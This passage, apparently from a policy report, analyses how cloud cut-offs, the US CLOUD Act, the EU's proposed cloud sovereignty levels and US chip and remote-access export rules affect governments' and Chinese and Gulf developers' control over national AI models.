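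A cloud company can thus see how much a customer stores, where, and which services it pays for, but it cannot tell from an invoice whether the data is intercepted phone calls or weather records. In this case the company investigated only after journalists had published. Cloud companies may likewise not notice when a military trains a dangerous model on their machines, because usage records might reveal a large training run but probably not its purpose. Microsoft also sells a service that it says keeps data unreadable to its own staff during processing, and customers who bought it would be even harder to check.

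Smith's announcement covered only specified subscriptions, and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. A senior Microsoft executive had written to the ministry late the previous week, giving it a few days' notice. According to the Guardian's report, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reproduces in part, Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the move went ahead, Microsoft's decision ended its own role in the surveillance but did little to stop it.

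Outsiders pushed Microsoft towards the decision. AP had investigated the Israeli military's use of its products in February 2025, and a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, as The New Arab noted. Human Rights Watch, Access Now and other groups welcomed the September decision but asked for further steps in a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025). If selling the storage was wrong, selling other services to the same military may have been wrong too. An equally serious worry is that a private company wrote the rule, judged the evidence and carried out the penalty against a state's armed forces. People who approve of this result might not approve if the next company objected to a policy they supported.

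Defence ministries face a greater risk than civilian ones because military work is more likely to conflict with a cloud company's terms. Israel's close alliance with the United States did not stop Microsoft from disabling some services to an Israeli military unit. A defence ministry that puts an intelligence model on a commercial cloud has to consider the provider's rules and employees as well as foreign governments.

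### Government orders, cautious readings and terms of use

Microsoft had a different motive each time. It suspended Khan's mailbox to comply with its own government. It seems to have cut off Nayara for fear of breaching another government's sanctions, and it acted against Unit 8200 to enforce its own terms of use. These motives overlap with other influences, since Microsoft says the ICC took part in the first decision, while protesters and journalists pressed for the last. How much a customer can do next partly depends on whether a state ordered the cut-off or the company chose it.

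State-ordered and company-chosen cut-offs differ mainly in whether the customer can switch providers. An American sanctions order binds every American provider on the same day, and it may deter European ones as well. Khan could not have moved to Google, and the court spent a year preparing to do without American software. A company's terms of use bind only its own customers. A customer who loses Azure for breaking Microsoft's rules may be able to buy the same service from Amazon, Google or Oracle within weeks, unless they have the same rule and enforce it. Company-chosen cut-offs are therefore a weak way to stop dangerous uses of AI, and a much smaller threat to a national model than state-ordered ones.

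The remedies also depend on who decided to cut off the service. If the company decided, the customer can negotiate with it or sue it, as Nayara did, and the company can reverse its decision in a day. If a government ordered the cut-off, the company cannot reverse it, and the customer needs a licence from the government, a court ruling against it or a political settlement. The ICC's member countries are now in that position, with a deadline in April.

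The speed of a cutoff is weaker evidence of who decided on it. Anthropic complied with Lutnick's letter within hours. Microsoft took seven weeks to act on the Guardian's report because it was investigating, but it cut off Nayara within days of the EU's listing, with no public sign of any deadline. A company that misreads a sanctions rule can act about as fast as one that has received a direct order, and it doesn't have to warn the customer.

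### Microsoft's promises to European governments

On 30 April 2025, before the news about Khan broke, Microsoft announced five "digital commitments" to Europe, one of which concerned continuity of service. Microsoft said that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order by every legal means, including in court. The Atlantic Council reported that Smith told an audience in Brussels the company "will go to court". Microsoft also said it would place its European data centres under a board of only European nationals and keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners would have the right to use if a court forced Microsoft to stop.

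Microsoft's promise first covered an order against its operations in Europe as a whole. In September 2025 it added a clause to its standard data protection terms that covers orders to stop serving particular customers, which is closer to what happened to Khan. According to Microsoft, the clause applies automatically to the European Commission and to national, federal and regional government customers in the EU, countries preparing to join it, and several others, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. It binds the American parent company and all its subsidiaries.

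Microsoft has made a real concession by accepting a duty to fight its own government, and a customer could sue if it failed to. Its record makes the promise somewhat more credible, since it sued the Obama administration four times and won a Supreme Court case during Trump's first term. But Smith's examples concerned customers' data and the rights of immigrant employees, and defying a president over sanctions is harder.

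The promise also does not cover any of the three customers from 2025. The ICC is an international organisation and does not appear on Microsoft's list of covered customers. Nayara is a private company in India, and Unit 8200 belongs to a government outside Europe. Many national models would not be covered either. A European start-up that builds a model with public money is not a government customer, and an institute in Abu Dhabi or Seoul is not covered, whoever funds it.

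Microsoft has also promised only to contest orders, and it can still switch off the service while the case goes on, since ignoring a sanctions order would risk prosecution. The clause applies only when there is an order, so it would not help a European ministry that lost its account because Microsoft's lawyers had read a rule too cautiously, or because Microsoft thought the ministry had broken its terms of use. Both happened to other customers within five months of the April announcement.

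The back-up plan for a lost court case is the hardest part to judge because nobody has had to use it. Partners with Microsoft's code would still need data centres, GPUs and engineers who could run the system, and the code would become outdated without updates. Microsoft's arrangements in France and Germany go further. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, and Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, use their own staff to offer Azure from data centres in their own countries, separately from Microsoft's global cloud. A national model hosted there could probably keep running for a good while after an order to Microsoft to stop service. But Orange, Capgemini and SAP all do business with American banks and customers. If Washington sanctioned the ministry that owned the model, they would face the same choice ProcoliX faced over the ICC, and they have far more to lose.

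## US legal access to cloud data and the EU's proposed sovereignty levels

In the three 2025 disputes, the customer knew something had happened because a service stopped. An American court can also order a cloud company to hand over a copy of a customer's data while the service runs as usual, and the customer may never find out. For a national model, the US would be using dependence for oversight without the model owner's consent. In response, the European Commission has proposed ranking cloud services partly by how well they resist such orders.

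### How an American order reaches data stored abroad

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute between US prosecutors and Microsoft. The prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's mailbox in 2013, but Microsoft refused to hand over messages stored in Dublin. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress changed the law by passing the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case, and the Court then dropped the case.

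The Act applies to companies that sell communication, storage or computing services to the public and are under the jurisdiction of American courts. These include US providers and foreign providers that do enough business in the United States. They must preserve or disclose data in their possession, custody or control wherever it is stored, including in Europe, because the judge's order applies to the company and the company can retrieve the files. Courts will usually treat a parent company as controlling its European subsidiary's data if the parent can get that data when it wants to.

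Congress extended the existing orders under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to data stored anywhere in the world. The more revealing the data, the harder the order is to get. To read the content of files or messages, investigators in practice need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. To get records of how a customer used a service, they need a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to an investigation. For basic details, such as a customer's name and means of payment, a subpoena is enough. A judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the demand.

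The provider has 14 days to object if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". According to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), the court then weighs the interests of both governments, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less damaging way to get it. But a government qualifies only if it has signed an agreement with Washington on access to data. Britain and Australia were the first to sign, and the EU opened talks in 2019. Until the EU has an agreement in force, a provider holding a German ministry's files cannot use this route. It can still ask the court to respect foreign law under older case law, but American judges have often ordered disclosure anyway. Since EU data protection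 law does not recognise a foreign court's order on its own, the provider might have to break one law to obey the other.

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets American intelligence agencies compel American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a judge approving each target.

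### What investigators could take from a national model

No court seems to have ruled on whether these orders reach a model's weights, so the answer has to come from the wording of the 1986 statute and its amendments. The clearest case is the provider's own logs of who rented which machines and when. These are records about a customer, which investigators can get without showing probable cause. Investigators need a warrant for content, which includes logs of what people asked a chatbot and what it answered, and the documents that developers uploaded for training.

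It is less certain that the statute covers model weights, because Congress wrote it with messages and stored files in mind. But it defines an electronic communication as a transfer of data "of any nature", and it covers material that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer has sent. A model trained on rented GPUs from text its developers uploaded fits that description fairly well. The developers could argue that a model is a product, not a communication, but a court would probably side with the prosecutors. It is also unsettled whether a foreign government could claim immunity for files it keeps with an American company.

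A prosecutor would still need grounds to believe a crime had been committed to get a warrant. One who suspected that a foreign laboratory had built its model from an American company's trade secrets could plausibly ask for the training logs and weights as evidence. Whoever obtained the weights would have the whole model and could run it. Training a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime, so officials who were worried only about a foreign model's safety would usually lack grounds for a warrant. The CLOUD Act is therefore a poor tool for checking compliance with an AI agreement, even though it can expose an entire national model.

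Customers can limit the exposure by encrypting stored files with keys the provider does not hold, since the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and protecting it while it runs requires special hardware.

### The French Senate's question and Washington's answer

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded.

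His answer described the law accurately and did not admit to any past transfer, although critics have often quoted only the first half. The lack of past transfers is evidence that the risk is low in an ordinary year, but it is weaker evidence about the risk during open conflict. For example, Microsoft had no record of closing an international prosecutor's mailbox before 2025.

Four months after his July cable on kill switches, Rubio told diplomats to answer complaints about data as well. His memo of 23 November 2026, which Reuters saw, asks them to raise the matter with foreign governments by 19 December. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Reuters report, Rubio named a French cloud certification scheme, the EU's proposal and debates in Malaysia. He argued that governments were using worries about American access to justify policies that could cause American companies to lose public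 contracts. He also wrote that the CLOUD Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". The Justice Department defends the Act on the grounds that investigators need electronic evidence for terrorism, violent crime, child exploitation and cybercrime, and that criminals' data is often abroad.

The comparison with China is partly fair. A Chinese company must assist the state's intelligence work and has no independent court to turn to, whereas an American prosecutor must persuade a judge, who can refuse. Section 702 weakens this contrast because it does not require a judge to approve each target. The US government could also point out that a 2023 EU regulation similarly lets prosecutors demand data from providers that serve Europeans, wherever the data is stored. But European governments object that the judge is American and that their own authorities have no part in the decision.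 Better safeguards in American law would not satisfy a government that wants no foreign court to have the power to order access to its data.

### American technology under European owners

France already requires state bodies to use cloud services with a qualification called SecNumCloud for their most sensitive data. The country's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants the qualification for three years, with an audit each year. To qualify, a service must have technical security and protection from legal demands made outside the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may own at most 24% of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together may own at most 39%.

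American companies have responded with two kinds of "sovereign" cloud. In the first, the American company still owns the service. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own European companies and staff and is separate from Amazon's other regions, but an American court would probably find that Amazon controls the data because it owns those companies. In the second, a European company owns and runs the service and licenses the software from an American one. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, uses Google's technology and has obtained the French qualification. Bleu and Delos use Microsoft's technology.

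If Google were ordered to hand over S3NS customers' files, it should have nothing to produce, because it does not hold them. A prosecutor could argue that supplying software updates gives Google control over the data, but that argument would be strained, and nobody appears to have tried it. S3NS is no better placed than Bleu and Delos to withstand a cut-off, since it could keep running but without updates. A ministry therefore has good reason to choose such a cloud if it mainly fears that someone will copy its model, but less reason if it mainly fears losing updates.

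### The Commission's four levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" on a common EU scale and tell public bodies which they may buy. The proposal cites as its starting point that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market and that the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

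The table shows the main differences. The last column gives estimates from the Commission's impact assessment, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The estimates are based on discussions with only three public authorities, so the true shares could be quite different.

| Level | Can a non-EU company own the provider? | Staff | Who checks | Estimated share of public-sector uses |
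|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, through a company established in the EU | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | The provider assesses itself | 70% |
| 2 | Yes, if the provider proves that the owner's country cannot interfere | In the EU | Independent auditor, with a yearly review | 20% |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens in the EU | Independent auditor, with a yearly review | 9% |
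| 4 | No | EU citizens in the EU | Independent auditor, and a cybersecurity certificate of the highest grade | 1% |

At the lower levels, customers' data, including logs, must stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise. Large American companies already offer most of what Level 1 requires. Its one demanding condition excludes providers whose home country requires companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, as China has since 2021.

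Level 2 addresses the cases of 2025. A provider under foreign control must show that it has prevented the foreign state or parent company from reading customers' data, interrupting or degrading the service, or making the provider apply foreign sanctions that European law does not accept. It must also list its software components, block remote features in foreign software that could disrupt the service, have outsiders audit the source code of security-relevant parts, and keep a plan for replacing a supplier that fails or falls under foreign restrictions. These duties also apply at level 3.

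For level 3, the Commission could name "associated" countries whose companies may apply. These countries must meet EU data protection standards, keep their markets open to European clouds and have no way to make providers cut off service or apply their sanctions. The United States would find the last condition hard to meet after its measures against the ICC prosecutor and Anthropic. When she presented the proposal, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 very difficult for American companies.

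At level 4, no foreign company may control how the service's software develops or who maintains it. That probably rules out S3NS, Bleu and Delos, though all three could aim for level 3.

The European Commission's criteria cover software but not hardware, so a cloud at any level may run on Nvidia's chips. Read literally, though, the level 4 rule would exclude any service that needs Nvidia's drivers or CUDA, because Nvidia alone decides how they develop. The Commission does not say whether the most sensitive government models would have to run without that software or whether auditors should treat drivers as part of the chip.

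### Which public bodies would need which level

Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would have to assess which public activities help to preserve public order. It would consider defence, justice, policing, border control, national security, and essential sectors such as energy and health. Activities found to help preserve public order would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the assessment, and the Commission could overrule a choice it thought too low. Every other public body would need at least level 1. A body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so.

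Public buyers could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if the cost were disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors could make the same assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later make it compulsory for them.

A police force's model would therefore need level 2 or higher, while a town's chatbot for parking permits could stay on an American company's cloud at level 1. The rules bind public bodies buying cloud services for their own use, so they generally wouldn't cover a start-up that built a national model with public money. Developers of many national models would still choose their own cloud.

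### Two opposite complaints

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, calls the plan protectionist. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), its European office objects that the levels exclude trusted suppliers because of where they are headquartered. It expects each of the 27 governments to draw the line differently and fears that the rules will spread to banks and energy companies. It wants verifiable security criteria that apply regardless of a supplier's origin. The law firm CMS, in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, likewise thinks that a provider's nationality should count for less than the customer's actual control over its data.

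CCIA exaggerates when it says that no international provider could satisfy the framework. By the Commission's estimates, American companies could compete at the levels that cover 90% of public uses, and the Centre for European Reform (2026) reports a Commission estimate that non-EU providers would lose access to 1% to 10% of government cloud contracts. CCIA's worry about fragmentation is better founded, because governments could still assign the same activity to different levels. However, a service would need recognition only once for the whole EU, which is simpler than today's national schemes.

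The association also says that neither the EU itself nor any major technology-producing country meets the test for associated countries. Nayara's case supports this, since EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off the Indian refinery. But the test is meant to protect European customers from foreign governments, not from the EU's own sanctions. Purely technical criteria would also not have helped the ICC's prosecutor, whose mailbox Microsoft closed for legal reasons.

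In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude instead that the law would probably preserve the status quo. About 70% of public activities would never face a serious assessment of their dependence, because those activities do not count as matters of public order. Governments might come to treat the levels as a ceiling on what they may demand. Level 2 would admit American companies' sovereign clouds, and the Commission could later approve the United States for level 3. Warso and Irion propose giving oversight to an independent board of national authorities, because the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure. Rubio's memo, which came a month before a deadline for lobbying, makes that concern look reasonable.

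They also object that the criteria omit hardware, and that the ban on using data to train foreign AI systems covers data generated by using the service but may not cover everything a customer uploads. The second gap may be smaller than it looks, because the list of evidence for auditors includes contracts that protect data "processed or generated" through the service, though that list is only indicative.

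The two complaints conflict mostly over level 2, where the text can be read either way. If auditors took the condition that foreign states cannot access the data literally, Carniaux's testimony alone would disqualify Microsoft's own cloud. If they accepted contracts, separate staff and encryption as enough, most American providers could pass. Agence Europe reports that the Commission thinks non-European companies could qualify if they demonstrate the absence of foreign interference, which suggests the looser reading. If so, Open Future's forecast is more accurate for nine-tenths of public uses.

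### What a switch would cost, and when

The Commission estimates that moving public systems would cost between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030. A medium-sized municipality would spend €4.7 million to €6 million over five years and move about 30% of its systems, and a ministry would spend €16.6 million to €18.6 million. The Commission also expects public authorities to save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, according to Agence Europe. Much of the saving would come from buying jointly, which governments could also do with American suppliers, so the saving is a weak argument for switching to European ones.

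European companies can already supply ordinary cloud services. The International Institute of Communications' *April 2026 Regulatory Watch* (2026) notes that the Commission awarded a six-year contract for sovereign cloud services to four of them, from Luxembourg, Germany, France and Belgium. AI services are harder for them to supply. In the Commission's public consultation, 48% of those who answered the question said that only the largest cloud companies could supply AI computing services, and 3% said that European providers could. The EU is also short of data centres. The Commission expects demand to exceed capacity by about 19 gigawatts in 2036 if policy does not change, which is more than the EU's total capacity in 2025.

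The proposal therefore also aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits, and to reserve public AI computing for priority projects. The Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the cloud and AI computing market by 2035, but its most optimistic forecast without new measures is 17%. Government contracts alone are unlikely to double European providers' share of a fast-growing market in which competitors can outspend them many times over.

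The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, have yet to agree their positions. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported support among members of the Parliament in November for greater European control. A Council progress report says most of the market should stay open to like-minded partners. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech, predicts that the sovereignty levels will be one of the main disputes between the Parliament and the Council. The Council aims for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. With a year for the assessments and up to another for migration, some ministries might not have to leave their current clouds until the end of 2029.

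## How US licences for chips and rented computing affect Chinese and Gulf model developers

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits which customers data centres outside the United States may serve with American chips, whereas the EU's proposal would limit which cloud services European public bodies may buy. The US rule mainly targets Chinese AI developers, who rent abroad the Nvidia chips that they cannot freely import. It also adds a licence requirement for five other countries and keeps the licensing system under which the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy chips in exchange for promises about security, reporting and ownership.

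### Buying chips and renting them

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Until January 2026, BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to licence applications for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, meaning that it expected to refuse them. It now judges each application to export these chips to China on its merits. The new policy (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption for Chinese companies that wanted the same chips in a third country, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

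*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that under the BIS opinions on cloud computing, a data centre could let a Chinese company rent chips it could not have bought. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever the chips are sent, but told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing activities.

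According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. It also covers indirect access, so placing an intermediary between the data centre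 and a Chinese customer does not remove the licence requirement. BIS will review applications case by case.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US rules' measure of a chip's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator must add up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. The law firm adds that the rule still applies after the chips are sold. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The chips also remain covered if they are built into a foreign-made server.

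BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. A Chinese online shop can therefore keep renting large amounts of computing for its recommendations, although a cloud operator might struggle to tell from outside whether a customer's GPUs are ranking videos or training a language model.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a neocloud, a company that buys AI chips mainly to rent out their computing power. Nobody will switch off its existing machines, but its business depends on buying the next generation of chips. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers they could also face lawsuits for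 serving Chinese clients. Many operators will probably stay well below the threshold, much as ProcoliX dropped the International Criminal Court before it had to.

BIS attached the duty to the hardware, which it has always controlled, and made the licence depend on who uses it. It did not declare that renting a computer is an export, the argument implied by the June order against Anthropic. This approach has a stronger legal footing, and as Wiley's alert says, it narrows the old opinions without overturning them. Morrison Foerster nevertheless calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals contestable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations,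 an American think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened before with a BIS rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so TPP varies with the length used, and the rules use the highest value. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). A total of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The table repeats the calculation for four generations of Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

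| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 on 16-bit numbers | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) and H200 | 989 on 16-bit numbers | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200, in its fastest version | 10,000 on 4-bit numbers | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300, in its fastest version | 15,000 on 4-bit numbers | 60,000 | 200 |

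Nvidia sells the fastest version of the B300 in cabinets of 72, so the third cabinet crosses the threshold. The Business Times reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 per hour in late November. At that price, renting 200 for a year would cost about $12.6 million, which is modest for a leading AI company.

Most developers train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. The newest chips score highly because of their 4-bit arithmetic, so 200 B300s would train a model more slowly than 760 H100s, though the rule treats the two clusters as equal.

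DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention to its developer's low costs, took 2.8 million GPU hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. The cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the new threshold, and the run took about two months. On 760 of these chips, a cluster near the threshold, it would have taken five months. The threshold would therefore slow the training of a model that size but not prevent it. It constrains the models of late 2026 much more, since several have trillions of weights and developers also need chips for the many experiments before a final run.

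### A licence for Malaysia, a monthly report for Microsoft

The rule's second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning the chips might end up in China. Companies with American headquarters do not need the licence, but according to Stan, they have to file monthly reports.

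US licensing rules give American cloud companies an advantage over local companies in their home markets. Microsoft can add GPUs to its cloud region in Indonesia by reporting them, whereas the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat needs the US government's permission. A developer of an Indonesian national model that needs more computing next year may well get it sooner from Microsoft, and would then depend on an American cloud as well as American chips. The problem is worse for a company like Malaysia's YTL, which owns the Johor data centre and also develops ILMU, a Malay-language model. US concern about the data centre's Chinese tenant now makes it harder for YTL to buy chips for Malaysian users.

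The monthly reports let the US government use this dependence for oversight by showing where American companies are installing chips in those countries. BIS also threatens to use it to coerce governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and its possible responses include import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a temporary ban on exports to particular foreign companies. Unlike in the June order against Anthropic, Washington is telling governments to police their own data centres or risk losing trade.

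### Moonshot's and Z.AI's release schedules

On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, The Business Times published the first reports of how it affects Chinese developers, citing unnamed sources. They said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, in November. One source said the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

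Moonshot's estimate is the worst case. The company may keep some of its overseas chips, because the rule still allows rentals below the threshold and BIS might grant licences above it. Z.AI's delay also began before the rule. The same source blamed it partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing rivals from distilling their models. This is a separate lever, held by the American developers of hosted models, and it makes the effect of the chip rule hard to isolate.

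The companies are already adapting. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times larger. If independent tests confirm this, better design will have made up for much of the missing computing power, at least for one release.

Before the rule, Chinese developers were close behind the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI measured only cybersecurity skills and put open-weight models six to seven months behind. The difference is unsurprising, because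 developers can catch up on popular tests sooner than on specialised skills. Neither estimate includes models that American companies have built but not released.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so Raschka's three-month figure cannot reflect the remote-access rule. It shows how far behind Chinese developers were after four years of export controls, when they could still rent chips abroad and learn from American models' answers. Critics of the controls can say that a three-month lead is a small gain from four years of restrictions. Supporters can answer that the gap stayed small because Washington had left those two routes open. Both sides will have better evidence in 2027, once the February deadline has passed and one or two more Chinese models have come out.

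A slower release schedule would widen the gap, because a company's best model stays the same between releases while its competitors improve. If Moonshot released once a year instead of twice, its model would be about six months further behind just before each replacement, even if every new model came as close to the leaders as K3.1 Pro did. Other Chinese developers would release models during some of that time, unless they were short of the same chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, which is plausible on this reasoning.

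### What Chinese chips supply

Chinese developers who can't rent abroad can use domestic chips, the less powerful Nvidia chips that Washington has allowed, or older stock, some of it smuggled. The main difficulty with domestic chips is quantity rather than the quality of each chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,000, about three-quarters of an H100's, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which leaves little for all the Chinese companies that want it. Chinese factories also cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines.

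Software adds to the difficulty. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a training run, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Others have since had more success, at least with smaller systems. In January 2026 Z.AI said that it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei's chips. Chinese hardware can probably run existing models, and more of it will be used for training each year, but it could not replace the rented Nvidia clusters by February.

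Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, so his statement is good evidence that the controls constrain Chinese laboratories. It is weaker evidence that they keep China from dangerous capabilities, since a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can choose which projects to cut, and a government could direct scarce chips to military work first.

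### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have negotiated for American licences, while Chinese laboratories look for ways around them. Since 2023, BIS has required licences to export advanced AI chips to a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared that China would obtain the chips through Gulf companies. G42, the Emirati technology group at the centre of the country's AI plans, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. It sold those investments and began removing the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

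During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. According to the White House, the UAE promised to tighten its rules against diversion and to build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE.

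Permission to import the chips came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, on top of 21,500 under the Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October that other sales were stuck, partly because Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments in the United States settled first. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, for G42, and the same number for Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms.

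The table sets out what the governments and companies announced.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| National company | G42 | Humain |
| Long-term quantity | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them for data centres in the United States |
| Approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of the newest Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 of the newest Nvidia chips |
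| Main conditions | Security and reporting to BIS; removal of Chinese equipment; matching investment in the United States | Security and reporting to BIS |

The US government has approved far fewer chips than were announced, which helps it keep influence over buyers. Each new batch needs another licence, so the government can check how the buyer treated the last one before approving the next. It would lose much of this influence if it approved several years' supply at once.

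The 2026 rules do not loosen the arrangement. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the Gulf states' group, which had been in doubt since BIS stopped enforcing the Biden administration's broader system in 2025. The exemption for companies with American headquarters covers only the five newly listed countries, so Microsoft needs a licence for GPUs in Abu Dhabi but not for the same GPUs in Jakarta. The remote-access rule also applies in the Gulf, so G42 would need a separate licence to rent Chinese companies chips with a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, which is less than 1% of the combined TPP of the 35,000 chips it may import.

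### What the conditions mean for Gulf models

Even the smaller quantity, 35,000 chips, is large for a national model. Its combined TPP would be about 2.1 billion, roughly a hundred times that of the cluster on which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B. Gulf developers used to rely on computing abroad. Falcon depended on Amazon's cloud, and G42's partners trained the first version of Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California. With their own chips at home, Gulf developers no longer need computing hosted abroad.

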